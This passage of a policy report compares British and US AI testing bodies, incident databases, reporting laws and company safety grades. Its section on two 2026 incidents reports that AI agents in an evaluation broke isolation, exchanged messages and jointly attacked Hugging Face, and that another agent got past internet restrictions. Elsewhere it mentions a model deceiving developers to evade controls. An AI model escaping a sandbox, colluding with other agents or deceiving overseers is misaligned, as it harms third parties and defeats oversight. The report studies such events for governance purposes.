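| Yearly budget | £66 million | $10 million or $15 million, depending on the source |
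| Technical staff | More than 100 | No figure on NIST's page |
| Computing power | Priority access to public computing worth over £1.5 billion | No figure on NIST's page |
| Secret work | Tests unreleased models under agreements | Leads unclassified tests; other agencies run classified ones |
| Published work | A trends report, evaluations and the Inspect testing software | Evaluations of Chinese models and a research blog |
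| Route to a decision | Advice to developers, ministers and the prime minister | Part of the White House's framework for testing before release |

The British institute's budget is six to nine times that of the American centre, but this ratio is a poor guide to how much testing each government does. The British budget also pays for research into alignment, AI's influence on people's views and society's resilience, and the institute can give out more than £15 million in grants. The American figure leaves out the agencies that do classified work. According to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, an order of June 2026 told the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency to develop a secret benchmark for the cyber abilities of AI models. The same agencies decide how capable a model must be to fall under the order's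 framework. The US government may therefore have much more testing capacity than the centre's budget suggests, but outsiders can't check this.

British funding figures are easy to double-count. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reports £240 million for the institute from the 2025 settlement, which presumably funds most of its £66 million yearly budget rather than adding to it. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that the government announced a further £120 million in October 2026. That would raise the yearly budget to £106 million if spread over three years, or £96 million if spread over four.

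DSIT reports that the institute has tested more than 30 of the most advanced models, or about one a month between the institute's founding in November 2023 and the end of the 2025–26 financial year. The count doesn't distinguish a month of work by a large team from a few standard tests run over a weekend.

The order of June 2026 may also have affected what the US centre can publish. In a letter to two White House officials, the Office of Senator Budd (2026) cited press reports that the government had told the centre to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. The senator asked the officials to let publication continue where possible, and noted that under the order the NSA's director decides when to share the classified assessments with developers and researchers. Publication did not stop altogether. NIST announced the centre's assessment of GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai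 released on 16 June, a week after the first report of the instruction. But all the evaluations cited in the senator's letter and on NIST's page are of Chinese models, so they don't show that the centre would publish an unflattering result about an American one.

The centre may also be losing staff. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. A White House official said the reason was problems coordinating with the Commerce Department. The move could speed up decisions based on test results, but it would also take three senior people out of a body that, judging by its budget, is small compared with its British counterpart.

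### Money without access

In September 2026 the British institute, which Mint calls the best-funded of its kind in the world, could not test Mythos 5.1, one of the leading models. The institute wrote in a published letter that Anthropic had made clear no organisation outside the United States had access to it. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* cites a Politico report, based on two anonymous sources, that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers until the US government had tested them.

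A month later the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He did not name them all, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. Ministers never confirmed that the institute had lost access more widely. But Narayan described weeks of talks with the US government and the developers to keep that access, and conceded that a country relying on someone else's technology can't assume any arrangement is permanent.

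The voluntary US review also had a gap in June, when OpenAI, Google and others were submitting their models but Meta had still not joined (Hale, *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*, 2026). The agreements can also change; Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported in May that the centre had renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to fit new instructions from the commerce secretary and the president's AI plan.

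A table entry of "has access agreements" needs a date and, ideally, a list of models. The share of the past year's major releases that the body tested before launch would be more informative. If developers released 20 major models and the body tested 12 before launch, its coverage was 60%, and readers could ask which eight it missed and why. Neither government publishes this figure in its description of its testing body.

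### Why counting institutes misleads

Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that ten other countries have set up organisations like the British one, often with British help. Bodies with similar names do different jobs, so the 11 governments may not all be able to test a frontier model.

Some public testing bodies have legal powers that the British and American ones lack. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lets the European Commission's AI Office evaluate a general-purpose model to investigate serious risks, or to judge compliance when the developer's information is not enough. The Commission, as the regulator, can request access to the model, including its source code, and can fine a developer that refuses. The US centre's mandate, by contrast, includes guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments.

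Others mainly do research or barely exist as institutions. The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance (Beijing-AISI) co-led the World Internet Conference assessment of 24 countries. Comparing governments from public documents is useful, but it takes different skills and equipment from testing an unreleased model. The French centre that the *Global Index for AI Safety* counted was still only a plan.

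Counting the bodies also treats them as independent. Those that test the most capable models mostly rely on the same few American companies for access, so one decision by a company or the US government could cut off several of them at once. Ten institutes that share this weakness provide much less security than ten with separate sources of access. Institutes that lost access could still check one another's methods, study models that anyone can download and advise their own governments.

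Researchers can avoid most of this by counting tasks instead of names. Counting the public bodies that tested an unreleased frontier model for cyber risks this year gives a smaller but more informative number than counting the countries that have an institute.

### Voluntary and statutory access

Neither the British nor the American body can make a developer hand over a model. The US order of June 2026 asked companies to offer the government their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* explains that the order explicitly created no licensing or permit requirement.

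Supporters of voluntary access argue that it gets testers more information than a law would. The AI Security Institute says its close collaborations with developers give it "privileged access" to their methods, which it uses to support their decisions about safety. A statute has to list what a company must provide, and a reluctant company can provide only that. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, points out that an institute may not know what to ask for. A company that trusts the testers can tell them about a worrying result in its own experiments, which it might not mention unprompted if it saw them as adversaries.

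Voluntary arrangements are also quicker to change, which matters when the models being tested change every few months. The US administration adds that compulsory steps would slow innovation. Britain has a further reason for caution because it has no major developer of its own, and a company that disliked a British law could release its model elsewhere first.

The case against relying on goodwill is partly that companies can withdraw it and partly that the wrong companies may offer it. A careful developer has little to fear from a test, whereas a careless one has good reason to stay away, so a voluntary scheme may cover the models that need it least. Thurnherr also expects companies to hold back information if they stop trusting an institute that can't compel them. An institute in that position has a motive to be tactful about its findings. (She notes that good relations would matter less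 if the institutes gained legal powers.)

British politicians have cited cases to argue for a law, though not all of them are about access. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, a record of a House of Lords debate, includes one peer's complaint that Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos although the institute had found ways around their safeguards. The peer added that some of these workarounds could have yielded instructions for making dangerous substances. The minister confirmed that the institute had tested both models before launch. Westminster Brief also records Anneliese Dodds noting in the Commons that the institute's testing had not prevented xAI's Grok from producing more than three million sexualised images.

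| Case | What was missing | Would a right of access have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Meta and the US review, June 2026 | An agreement | Yes |
| Mythos 5.1 and the British testers, September 2026 | Access outside the United States | Perhaps, if the company wanted to sell the model in Britain |
| Fable 5 and Mythos, as the peer described them | A power to delay the launch | No, because the institute already had access |
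| Grok's images | Somebody to act on the risk | Not by itself |

The peer asked for a power to delay or prevent launches, which is a much larger step than a right to examine models. The peer's account also leaves open whether a safeguard bypass found before launch still worked afterwards. Anthropic may have fixed some of the weaknesses and judged the rest tolerable. A published list of what the institute found and what Anthropic changed would help to settle this, though parts of it would have to stay secret while the weaknesses remained.

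A draft bill from the House Science Committee (2026) would set out the US centre's duties in law and require its director to establish a process for voluntary agreements with developers. This statutory mandate would make the centre harder to abolish but would not give it access to more models. The EU has stronger powers, but they don't guarantee that models are tested before release, since the AI Act's duties apply to models that a company places on the European market.

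Governments can combine legal requirements with voluntary agreements. A law could require every large developer to announce upcoming releases and give testers a minimum level of access, while agreements covered more sensitive exchanges. Companies that would otherwise stay away would have to take part, and cooperative ones would not have to treat every conversation as a legal matter. Whether testers should also be able to stop a launch depends on how reliable their tests are, and the evidence on reliability is weaker.

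### Comparing results between institutes

Two public bodies can test the same open-weight model without asking permission. The British and American testers have both evaluated two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Britain's AI Security Institute found that their cyber abilities matched those of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, it had measured a gap of six to ten months.

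Readers can compare such a finding with the American one only if the testers used the same version of the model, the same tools, the same number of attempts and the same scoring rules. The gap between open and closed models can also depend on how long testers let them work. If both models fail nearly every hard task in a short run, they look equally good, and a difference may appear only in longer runs.

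Language adds another difficulty when institutes from several countries test a model together, because a second model used to mark the answers may be less accurate in some languages. If the marker is right 95% of the time in English but only 80% of the time in Swahili, the measured rates of dangerous answers could differ even if the true rate is 10% in both languages.

| | English | Swahili |
|---|---|---|
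| Dangerous answers correctly marked | 9.5% | 8% |
| Safe answers wrongly marked as dangerous | 4.5% | 18% |
| Reported rate of dangerous answers | 14% | 26% |

The model appears nearly twice as dangerous in Swahili even though it behaved the same in both languages. As in the sorting of research papers, one group is much larger than the other. Safe answers far outnumber dangerous ones, so wrongly marking even a small share of them as dangerous can greatly inflate the dangerous count. Having Swahili speakers mark a sample by hand would reveal the problem. A poor translation could also make the model look safer than it is by turning a dangerous request into a harmless or meaningless one.

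Joint tests are most useful when the participants agree on everything they can and then change one thing at a time. If one institute changes the language, the budget and the grader at once, nobody can tell which change caused a different result. Participants may learn more about their tests than about the model, but that knowledge is still useful before a government bases a decision on a foreign institute's findings.

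Institutes can't always share the information needed for a fair comparison. Thurnherr sorts information by how risky it would be for the British and American bodies to share it with others. General evaluation standards and software such as Inspect pose little risk. Detailed methods for drawing out dangerous abilities fall into a grey area because criminals could use them too, but a second institute would need them to explain why its result differed. She would not share results by default before a model's release, since a leak could help competitors and damage the developer's trust.

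She also warns against every institute using the same tests. If ten institutes adopt one set of tasks, their results will be comparable, but they will all miss whatever the tasks leave out. Some duplication is useful because an institute that assesses a model independently may find problems that others missed.

### What developers choose to tell

Under a voluntary arrangement, the developer decides whether to give a public body a model to test, how long before launch to do so, and whether to include a version without filters. It may also change the model after the test. The testers can examine what the model does, but they depend on the developer for much of what they know about how it made the model, what its own tests found and what it plans to release next.

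If a company says nothing about testing, the American arrangement also leaves the public unable to tell whether its model passed, failed or was never submitted. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September 2026 that the government had kept its testing framework confidential. Neither the government nor the companies have to publish results or disclose who took part. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, chose to say that the company had submitted its Astra model.

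The British institute publishes some unwelcome findings. On 28 September it reported that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on software supply chains more often than earlier OpenAI models. This is good evidence that voluntary access doesn't prevent criticism of a major developer, but it can't show how often the institute has softened or withheld a finding, because outsiders don't see what it leaves out.

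Open-weight models reduce this dependence, since testers can download them, remove their filters, run them for as long as they like and publish the results without risking future access. But these models are already public, so testers can warn users about them but can't keep the models from them. And governments most want early access to the best closed models.

This dependence extends to the institute's advice to the prime minister. In November 2026 the institute wrote to Andy Burnham, the prime minister, that AI might advance faster than people's ability to control it, though it stressed how uncertain this was. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, the institute cited companies' growing use of AI to build their next models. This is happening inside the companies, and outsiders see only parts of it. Burnham cited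 the letter in Parliament, so the institute can clearly reach decision-makers. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he had also telephoned the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind to ask what they were seeing in their own research.

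## Judging whether a country can respond to AI incidents

Even the best testing before release will miss some dangers. When a model causes harm, a government needs people who notice it, know whom to tell and can stop it from spreading. An assessor has to look beyond the government's written plans, because a plan that nobody has rehearsed may be useless in a real incident.

### From detection to review

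In the earlier example, an ambulance service's AI agent misdirects half the fleet. Detection happens when somebody realises that the agent, not the traffic, is causing the delays. The service reports the failure to an authority, whose staff triage it by deciding how urgent it is compared with everything else in their queue. Containment means stopping the harm, here by giving dispatchers back control of the vehicles. If ambulance services abroad use the same agent, their governments need a warning. Recovery is the return to normal work, with or without a repaired agent. A review then establishes what went wrong and whether the repair worked.

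The order is only approximate, since dispatchers should take back control long before any official reads a report.

| Stage | Evidence of a plan | Evidence that people can carry it out |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Monitoring rules and named staff | The share of past incidents that staff found before victims or journalists did |
| Report | A channel, a form and a deadline | Dated reports, including some of near misses |
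| Triage | Written criteria for urgency | The time from receipt to first decision, and a sample of the reports that staff set aside |
| Containment | The legal power and technical means to suspend a system | A timed drill or a real suspension |
| Notification across borders | Named contacts abroad | A message that a foreign office received and answered |
| Recovery | A fallback procedure | A record of the service running without the AI system, and of checks before the system returned |
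| Review | A duty to investigate | A published review, and later proof that somebody made the changes |

For each stage, an assessor can record whether the arrangement exists on paper, whether staff have exercised it and whether they have used it in a real incident. An exercise can reveal that a telephone number is out of date or that only a foreign supplier can switch the system off. If a country has had no serious incident, an exercise is the strongest evidence an assessor can fairly expect. But the organisers choose the scenario and usually the date, so staff may do better than they would in an unexpected incident.

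The World Internet Conference assessors already look separately for emergency plans, exercises, handled incidents and reviews, but they then combine the answers into tiers (about 40% of the 24 countries had stable arrangements for incident response). Companies' descriptions of themselves also need to be checked for each of these separately. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) quotes OpenAI as saying that it had incident response programmes and was still improving its protocols for AI safety incidents, which is evidence of a plan but doesn't show whether anyone had practised it.

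Planning how to detect AI incidents is hard because general-purpose models are used in so many settings. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) points out that these models can also show unexpected abilities after release and cause unanticipated kinds of incident. Staff who watch only for known failures will miss such incidents.

Containing an incident can also make it harder to review, because an engineer who quickly restores an earlier version of a model may erase the evidence of what went wrong. Until providers of high-risk systems have told the authorities, the EU's AI Act bars them from investigating in ways that alter the system and could hide the cause. An assessor can check whether emergency staff copied the logs in their last drill.

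### Deciding which reports to read first

An authority with a popular reporting channel may get more reports than it can investigate. Cebrian, Gómez and Fernández Llorca (2025), in *Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models*, simulated one that receives an average of 42 reports a month: 25 from ordinary users, 12 from organised public testing and five from experts. They compared reading reports in order of arrival, in random order, by priority, and by priority with an effort to cover every type of risk. They scored priority like this:

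priority = log(1 + accessibility × damage)

Accessibility runs from 0 to 1 and measures how easily someone could encounter or exploit the problem. (If officials simply take the highest score first, the logarithm makes no difference, because it never changes the order.)

The two priority rules did better at reducing high-impact risks, especially those that experts had found. But they could neglect widespread problems that ordinary users reported, and users who see no response may stop reporting. The reports the authority receives would then give it a distorted picture of the risks.

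Part of this result follows from the inputs. Cebrian and colleagues assumed that expert reports concern far greater damage than user reports, so a rule based on damage was bound to favour them. They also assumed that an expert report takes about five times as much work on average, so the experts' five reports a month make up 12% of the total but about 36% of the work. A real authority's figures would differ, but the risk of discouraging reports is plausible whatever the figures, so an assessor should ask to see some of the reports that officials put aside.

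### How two databases collect incidents

Few governments publish their incident reports, so surveys often rely on databases built from the news. The largest is the OECD's, and *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes how it has worked since November 2024. Event Registry, a news service, processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. About 1,000 events a day involve AI. One language model discards events that look irrelevant, and a larger one labels the rest as incidents, hazards or neither. The software then classifies each article separately and changes the event's label if most of its articles are classified differently. Finally, another model writes a summary, fills in details such as the country and the type of harm, and looks for duplicates.

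The OECD defines a hazard as an event in which an AI system could plausibly lead to harm, which is much broader than a near miss. The hazards in its *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* for 22 October 2026 include a Goldman Sachs forecast of job losses and a demonstration of a strong humanoid robot, and the incidents include job cuts at Barclays and Ukrainian drone strikes on Russian data centres. These are all real news stories, but a minister who wants to know how often AI systems fail would first have to remove most of them.

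The AI Incident Database is smaller and relies more on people. Booth (2026), in TIME, describes it as a crowd-sourced repository of media reports. Contributors submit articles, and editors research and number the cases. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) uses the database's count of 233 incidents for 2024. The OECD's software found 7,979 in ten months of that year.

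Human editors catch some errors that software makes, but how they search affects the incident count. The AI Incident Database (2026) added 109 incidents between February and April 2026, many of them older events. One editor had been searching news and fact-checking sites in the Balkans and the rest of south-eastern Europe. Someone who plotted new entries by country could mistake the results of that search for a sudden increase in danger from AI there.

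Both databases also depend on what journalists find interesting. An analysis by the AI Incident Database found that its early cases were mostly about racism and sexism in search algorithms. Robots and self-driving cars became prominent between 2015 and 2018. Coverage of robots then fell sharply, while coverage of self-driving cars kept growing. The analysis suggests that reporters had lost interest in robots, though robots may have become safer.

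### Explaining the jump from 366 to 7,979

The OECD incident counts behind the *Global Index for AI Safety* rose abruptly, as the full series shows.

| Year | Incidents in the OECD's monitor, as the *Global Index for AI Safety* gives them |
|---|---|
| 2019 | 441 |
| 2020 | 376 |
| 2021 | 405 |
| 2022 | 366 |
| 2023 | 3,902 |
| 2024 (to October) | 7,979 |

Use of AI was growing well before 2023, yet the count drifted slightly downwards for four years and then rose more than tenfold in one. OpenAI had released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, which put AI in the hands of many more people and on many more front pages. It helps to break the count into parts:

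entries = harmful events × share that the press covers × share that the software accepts × entries per event

If harmful events doubled, journalists became two and a half times as likely to report each one, and each reported event produced two entries instead of one, the count would rise tenfold even though harm had only doubled. These figures are invented, but all three changes are plausible. Reporters who once wrote about a fake video would now call it an AI deepfake. Duplicates are a known problem because the current system collects articles for only four days after an event, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to appear as separate events. For example, a flaw in the PHP programming language appears on two consecutive days in October 2026, once as an incident and once as a hazard.

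The formula leaves out false alarms, which can produce a jump in recorded incidents without any harm. If software wrongly accepts 0.3% of AI news stories, and the number of stories rises from 100,000 to a million, false entries rise from 300 to 3,000.

The older software, which produced the totals in the table, probably made many such errors. According to OECD's *Event Registry data*, its developers trained it on 766 examples of incidents and 996 similar sentences that did not describe incidents. In testing, 89% of the incidents it reported were real. But real incidents made up 72% of the test examples and are a tiny share of the daily news, so its precision in use could have been far lower. It was also poor at identifying the type of harm, with a precision of 57%. Its definition of an AI system included simple statistical credit scoring.

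The OECD reports that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. Growing coverage is therefore a likely part of the explanation for the rise in reported incidents, but the falling share doesn't show that AI is getting safer. Enough news about product launches would lower the share even if twice as many people were harmed. Measuring danger would require dividing harm by use, as road safety researchers divide deaths by distance driven. AI companies publish little of the data needed to do this.

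The old totals in the table may not match the OECD's current data. They add up to 13,469, while the monitor held about 18,579 entries for all years in late October 2026. That leaves 5,110 for the following two years, or about seven a day. But the OECD says in one place that it adds around ten a day and in another that it adds 30. By 1 December, the monitor held about 19,533 entries, an increase of roughly 24 a day. The most likely explanation is that many of the old entries are no longer there, since the OECD has been reclassifying them by the new method. A surveyor should therefore download the whole series on one day and not add new figures to the totals cited in 2025.

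Counts in the smaller database also rose, but much more steadily. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026), citing Stanford's index, gives 149 incidents for 2023, 233 for 2024 and 362 for 2025, a rise of about 55% a year. It argues that such figures severely underestimate harm, because companies have commercial reasons to keep quiet and the law requires reports only of very serious events. That is probably right for harms inside companies, but other harms could still be overcounted, such as a deepfake of a politician that every newspaper covers.

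Comparing topics within one database is safer than comparing years, though it still measures media attention. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts the reports into 14 themes, including child safety and cyberattacks, and tracks each theme's share of coverage. The OECD plans to add court rulings and regulators' decisions to its monitor, which would make it rely less on the press.

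### A common form for reports

In February 2025 the OECD published *Towards a Common Reporting Framework for AI Incidents*, which sets out 29 standard criteria for incident reports, seven of them compulsory. The criteria cover what happened, the type and severity of the harm, who suffered it, the industry, and details of the AI system such as its data, model and task. The OECD's expert group discussed drafts at four meetings in 2024.

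Officials can use a common form to recognise the same problem in different places. If hospitals in Lisbon and Toronto record the model and the task in the same way, officials can see that the same product failed at both, which they may never notice from free-text reports in two languages.

The framework leaves each country to decide how to respond under its own policies. It creates no duty to report, so a country could adopt all 29 criteria and receive no reports. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) says the framework is meant to support both compulsory and voluntary reporting through the OECD's monitor. When the OECD described the monitor's current method, it was still developing the public submission process. Until that process opens, the monitor's entries come from the news.

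### Who has to report, and how fast

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report incidents, a duty that has applied since August 2025. It has a separate reporting duty for providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, but the EU has postponed its rules for those systems to December 2027 and August 2028 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). California's SB 53, which also requires incident reports, took effect in January 2026. New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, on 19 December 2025 (*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring*, 2026), and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. China's reporting duty comes from general rules on cybersecurity incidents, in force since November 2025.

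| Place | Who reports | What | To whom | How fast | Do near misses count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, most capable general models | Developers | Serious incidents | The Commission's AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code | No |
| EU, high-risk systems | Providers | Serious incidents | National market regulators | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure | No |
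| California | Frontier developers | Critical safety incidents | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | One kind |
| New York, from 2027 | Large frontier developers | Much the same as California | A new office in the financial regulator | 72 hours | One kind |
| China | Network operators | Cyber incidents above a set severity | For most, the provincial internet regulator | 4 hours for most; 1 hour for critical infrastructure | No |
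| United States, federal level | Nobody, under AI-specific law | – | – | – | – |

Under the EU law, an incident is serious only if it has already led to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

California's list includes deaths and injuries that result from stolen model weights or from loss of control. It also includes one kind of near miss, which developers must report even if nobody was hurt. This is when a model deceives the developer to get around the developer's controls, outside a test meant to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The thresholds of 50 casualties or $1 billion apply to a different entry, on harm from catastrophic risks.

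China has the shortest reporting deadline, but it applies to damage to networks, systems and data, so it may not cover a chatbot that gives thousands of people dangerous medical advice. China's 2023 rules on generative AI add a duty to report illegal content to the authorities, but set no deadline in hours. Researchers who count only laws that mention AI might find this duty but miss the duty to report damage to networks, systems and data.

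A shorter deadline isn't always better, because four hours after a failure a company may know only that something is wrong. The EU law allows an incomplete first report for this reason, and the voluntary code calls for a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. An assessor should check the deadlines for both the first and final reports. When the deadline period begins is just as important. Most of these deadlines run from when the company learns of the incident, so a company with poor monitoring can meet every deadline and still report months after the incident occurred.

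National authorities in the EU must pass serious incidents on to the Commission, but the other duties in the table do not extend across borders. Just Security's *Grok Showed the World What Ungoverned AI Looks Like* (2026) describes the response after xAI's chatbot began producing sexualised images of real people, including children, in December 2025. Malaysia and Indonesia banned the chatbot, Britain opened an investigation, French authorities raided offices, and Brazil's chief prosecutor set a five-day deadline. xAI then blocked the images only where they were illegal. Just Security proposes that national AI safety institutes exchange data within 24 to 48 hours whenever harm crosses a border. That would help when a failure is hidden, but this harm was already in the news, and governments still lacked a way to act together.

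### Two incidents of 2026

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible and moved to contain them that day.

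The victim made the attack public four days before the developer traced it to its own agents. This suggests that detection was weak, particularly given the scale of the activity. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated and found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack.

The evidence for review is much better. On 26 August, 37 days after OpenAI had identified the agents, OpenAI, METR and another outside group, Redwood, published reports. OpenAI had also paused some of its training for two weeks. It is less clear whether the corrections worked. On 20 September another agent in a training run got past restrictions on its internet access, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped the run and paused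 more of its work. A review that leads to changes can still leave a related weakness in place, so an assessor should look at what happened in the months after it.

The case is mostly evidence about companies, and the US government shouldn't get credit for OpenAI's technical report. California's law may not have required a report to the state, because the published accounts mention no deaths or injuries and it is debatable whether the agents' conduct meets the entry on deception. If the duty to report did apply from 20 July, the deadline was 4 August. The law exempts these reports from public records requests, so outsiders can't easily check whether the state received one. To assess the US government, a surveyor would need to know when officials learned of the attack, who told them, and whether they warned other countries whose developers use Hugging Face.

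The second case is an intrusion into an online portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June 2026. The Australian government received a report of it on 10 September, 84 days later. That is more than five times California's 15 days, but we would also need to know when somebody first noticed the intrusion to compare them fairly.

| If the responsible organisation noticed on | Time to report | Within California's 15 days? | Within New York's 72 hours? |
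|---|---|---|---|
| 18 June | 84 days | No | No |
| 1 September | 9 days | Yes | No |
| 8 September | 2 days | Yes | Yes |

The failure in the first row was in reporting, and a legal deadline might have helped. In the last row, almost all of the failure was in detection, so a stricter deadline would have saved two days at most. Australia's Privacy Act gives an organisation 30 days to assess a suspected data breach, but the 30 days start when the suspicion arises, so the deadline doesn't limit how long a breach can go unnoticed.

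Whatever the cause, the government couldn't begin its own containment or recovery during those 84 days. It had no reason to check the portal for this intrusion, warn patients or save records. If the portal kept access logs for only 60 days, it would have deleted those from 18 June on 17 August, more than three weeks before the report arrived. An assessor should ask how long agencies keep their logs and compare this with how long they took to learn of past incidents.

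### Prevention and emergency coordination

Both cases began with a failure of prevention. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) argues that AI companies' safety policies concentrate on prevention and neglect what happens when it fails. The policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind set thresholds at which a company must add safeguards or hold back a model. But these thresholds are internal, and each covers one type of hazard. They don't specify what a cloud provider, a power company or a regulator should do, or what each can expect the others to do, if a model escapes control or a cyberattack disables the safety systems of a biology laboratory.

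Prevention can't be perfect. Even safeguards that stop 99% of 1,000 dangerous attempts let ten through. Several organisations must then act together, and none has authority over all the others. Mengesha cites experiments in which players had to contribute money to avoid a simulated climate disaster. Cooperation collapsed when they didn't know where the danger threshold lay, even though they would have preferred to cooperate. Companies and governments that can't predict one another's reactions to an AI emergency may hold back in the same way. Each also has a reason to prepare too little, because it would bear the full cost of its preparations while everyone shared the benefits.

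Other fields have partly solved this problem. Under the International Health Regulations, countries must notify the World Health Organization of certain outbreaks within 24 hours of assessing them. Nuclear regulators share a scale for the severity of accidents, so they don't have to agree on terms during a crisis. AI has no equivalent. Mengesha doubts that AI can develop one through decades of experience, as these fields did, because a single failure could be too severe and happen too fast.

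The paper proposes a public registry of emergency scenarios. Developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and agencies would each file what they would do in a given scenario, what would trigger it and what resources they had set aside. The registry's staff would look for gaps and conflicts. Companies might also post a bond that they would lose if they failed to act as promised.

Mengesha acknowledges that organisations could file impressive plans that they cannot or do not intend to carry out. Officials might mistake a full registry for real preparation, and companies could lobby to keep awkward scenarios off the list. The registry would need exercises to expose these serious problems. Companies may also refuse to reveal their plans to competitors, though restricting access would reduce that concern.

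The claim that policy favours prevention fits companies' policies better than governments'. In the 24-country assessment, governments did somewhat better on monitoring, warning and response than on technical safety and evaluation. The conditions for the tiers differed between these areas, but the results give no sign that governments have neglected response in favour of testing. California also requires large developers to publish how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents. Mengesha doesn't measure spending or staff for either prevention or response, and accepts that prevention still deserves priority for risks to humanity's survival. The argument for spending more on response is that the next dollar might achieve more there, but nobody has yet shown this with figures.

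An assessor could try this on a small scale without waiting for a registry. They could give the same scenario to a regulator, a developer and a hospital, ask each what it would do in the first 24 hours, and check whether all three expect somebody else to make the first call.

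## Comparing AI companies

In an emergency involving a frontier model, the developer will usually have to act first, because it has the logs and can cut off users. Developers also test their models before any government sees them, and they employ many of the people who research how to make them safer. A survey of laws and public bodies misses most of this activity. For example, the EU has one of the strictest AI laws, but the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) ranked Mistral, a French developer, last of nine companies.

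### How the AI Safety Index produces a grade

The July 2026 edition is the fourth. The institute's staff chose companies mainly by how their models ranked on Arena, a public leaderboard, and included at least one each from North America, Europe and Asia. They gathered evidence until 3 June, so the grades don't reflect the July attack on Hugging Face.

The evidence covers 37 indicators and comes from company documents, benchmark results, news reports and a 35-question survey. The survey asks for information that companies rarely publish, such as whether outside testers have financial ties to them. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered it. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reports that five companies also answered for the December 2025 edition. xAI was one of them but has since stopped.

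| Domain | Indicators | Examples | Highest grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | Tests for dangerous capabilities; outside testing before release | C+ |
| Current harms | 9 | Safety benchmarks; serious incidents; military use | B− |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | Thresholds that trigger safeguards; who can stop a release | B− |
| Existential safety | 4 | Plans for controlling systems as capable as people or more so | D+ |
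| Governance and accountability | 4 | Company structure; protection of whistleblowers | B |
| Information sharing | 10 | Published rules for how models behave; positions on safety laws | B+ |

Seven outside experts graded the companies. They include Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Yi Zeng, whose *Global Index for AI Safety* used grades from an earlier edition. Each expert graded the domains closest to their field. They judged companies against an absolute standard and weighed the indicators as they saw fit. The institute averaged the experts' grades for each domain, then averaged the six domain grades.

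Giving each domain a sixth of the total has odd effects. Three of the four governance indicators concern whistleblowing, so if experts weighed them equally, whistleblowing would make up 12.5% of a company's score. In its *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025), the institute told companies how they could raise their scores "with relatively modest effort", and advised Anthropic to publish its full whistleblowing policy. Anthropic has since published one, which is probably an improvement, but a company can have a policy and still behave badly. The experts thought Meta's policy reasonable but marked the company down for enforcing an agreement that barred someone from criticising it.

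Anthropic came first with 2.66 points out of a possible 4.3, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01. The institute's table gives OpenAI a C, apparently because it rounds down and a C+ is worth 2.3 points. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) also reported a C, but the institute's text gives a C+. Rounding to the nearest grade would have given OpenAI a C+, Anthropic a B− and xAI, which failed with 0.65 points, a D−.

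One expert's opinion could also have changed xAI's result. In a domain graded by three experts, a grade one full letter higher from one of them would have raised xAI's total by about 0.06, enough for a D−. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't see how much the experts disagreed. Large differences, such as the two points between Anthropic and xAI, are much more reliable than the order of Z.ai (0.88) and Alibaba Cloud (0.87).

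According to the Future of Life Institute, no company had run a human uplift trial on the model the experts graded. Such a trial compares people with and without access to a model to measure how much it helps them do something harmful. Almost no company had let truly independent reviewers check its safety tests. Comparing companies with one another would not reveal these gaps, because the leaders have them too.

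### How SaferAI rates written promises

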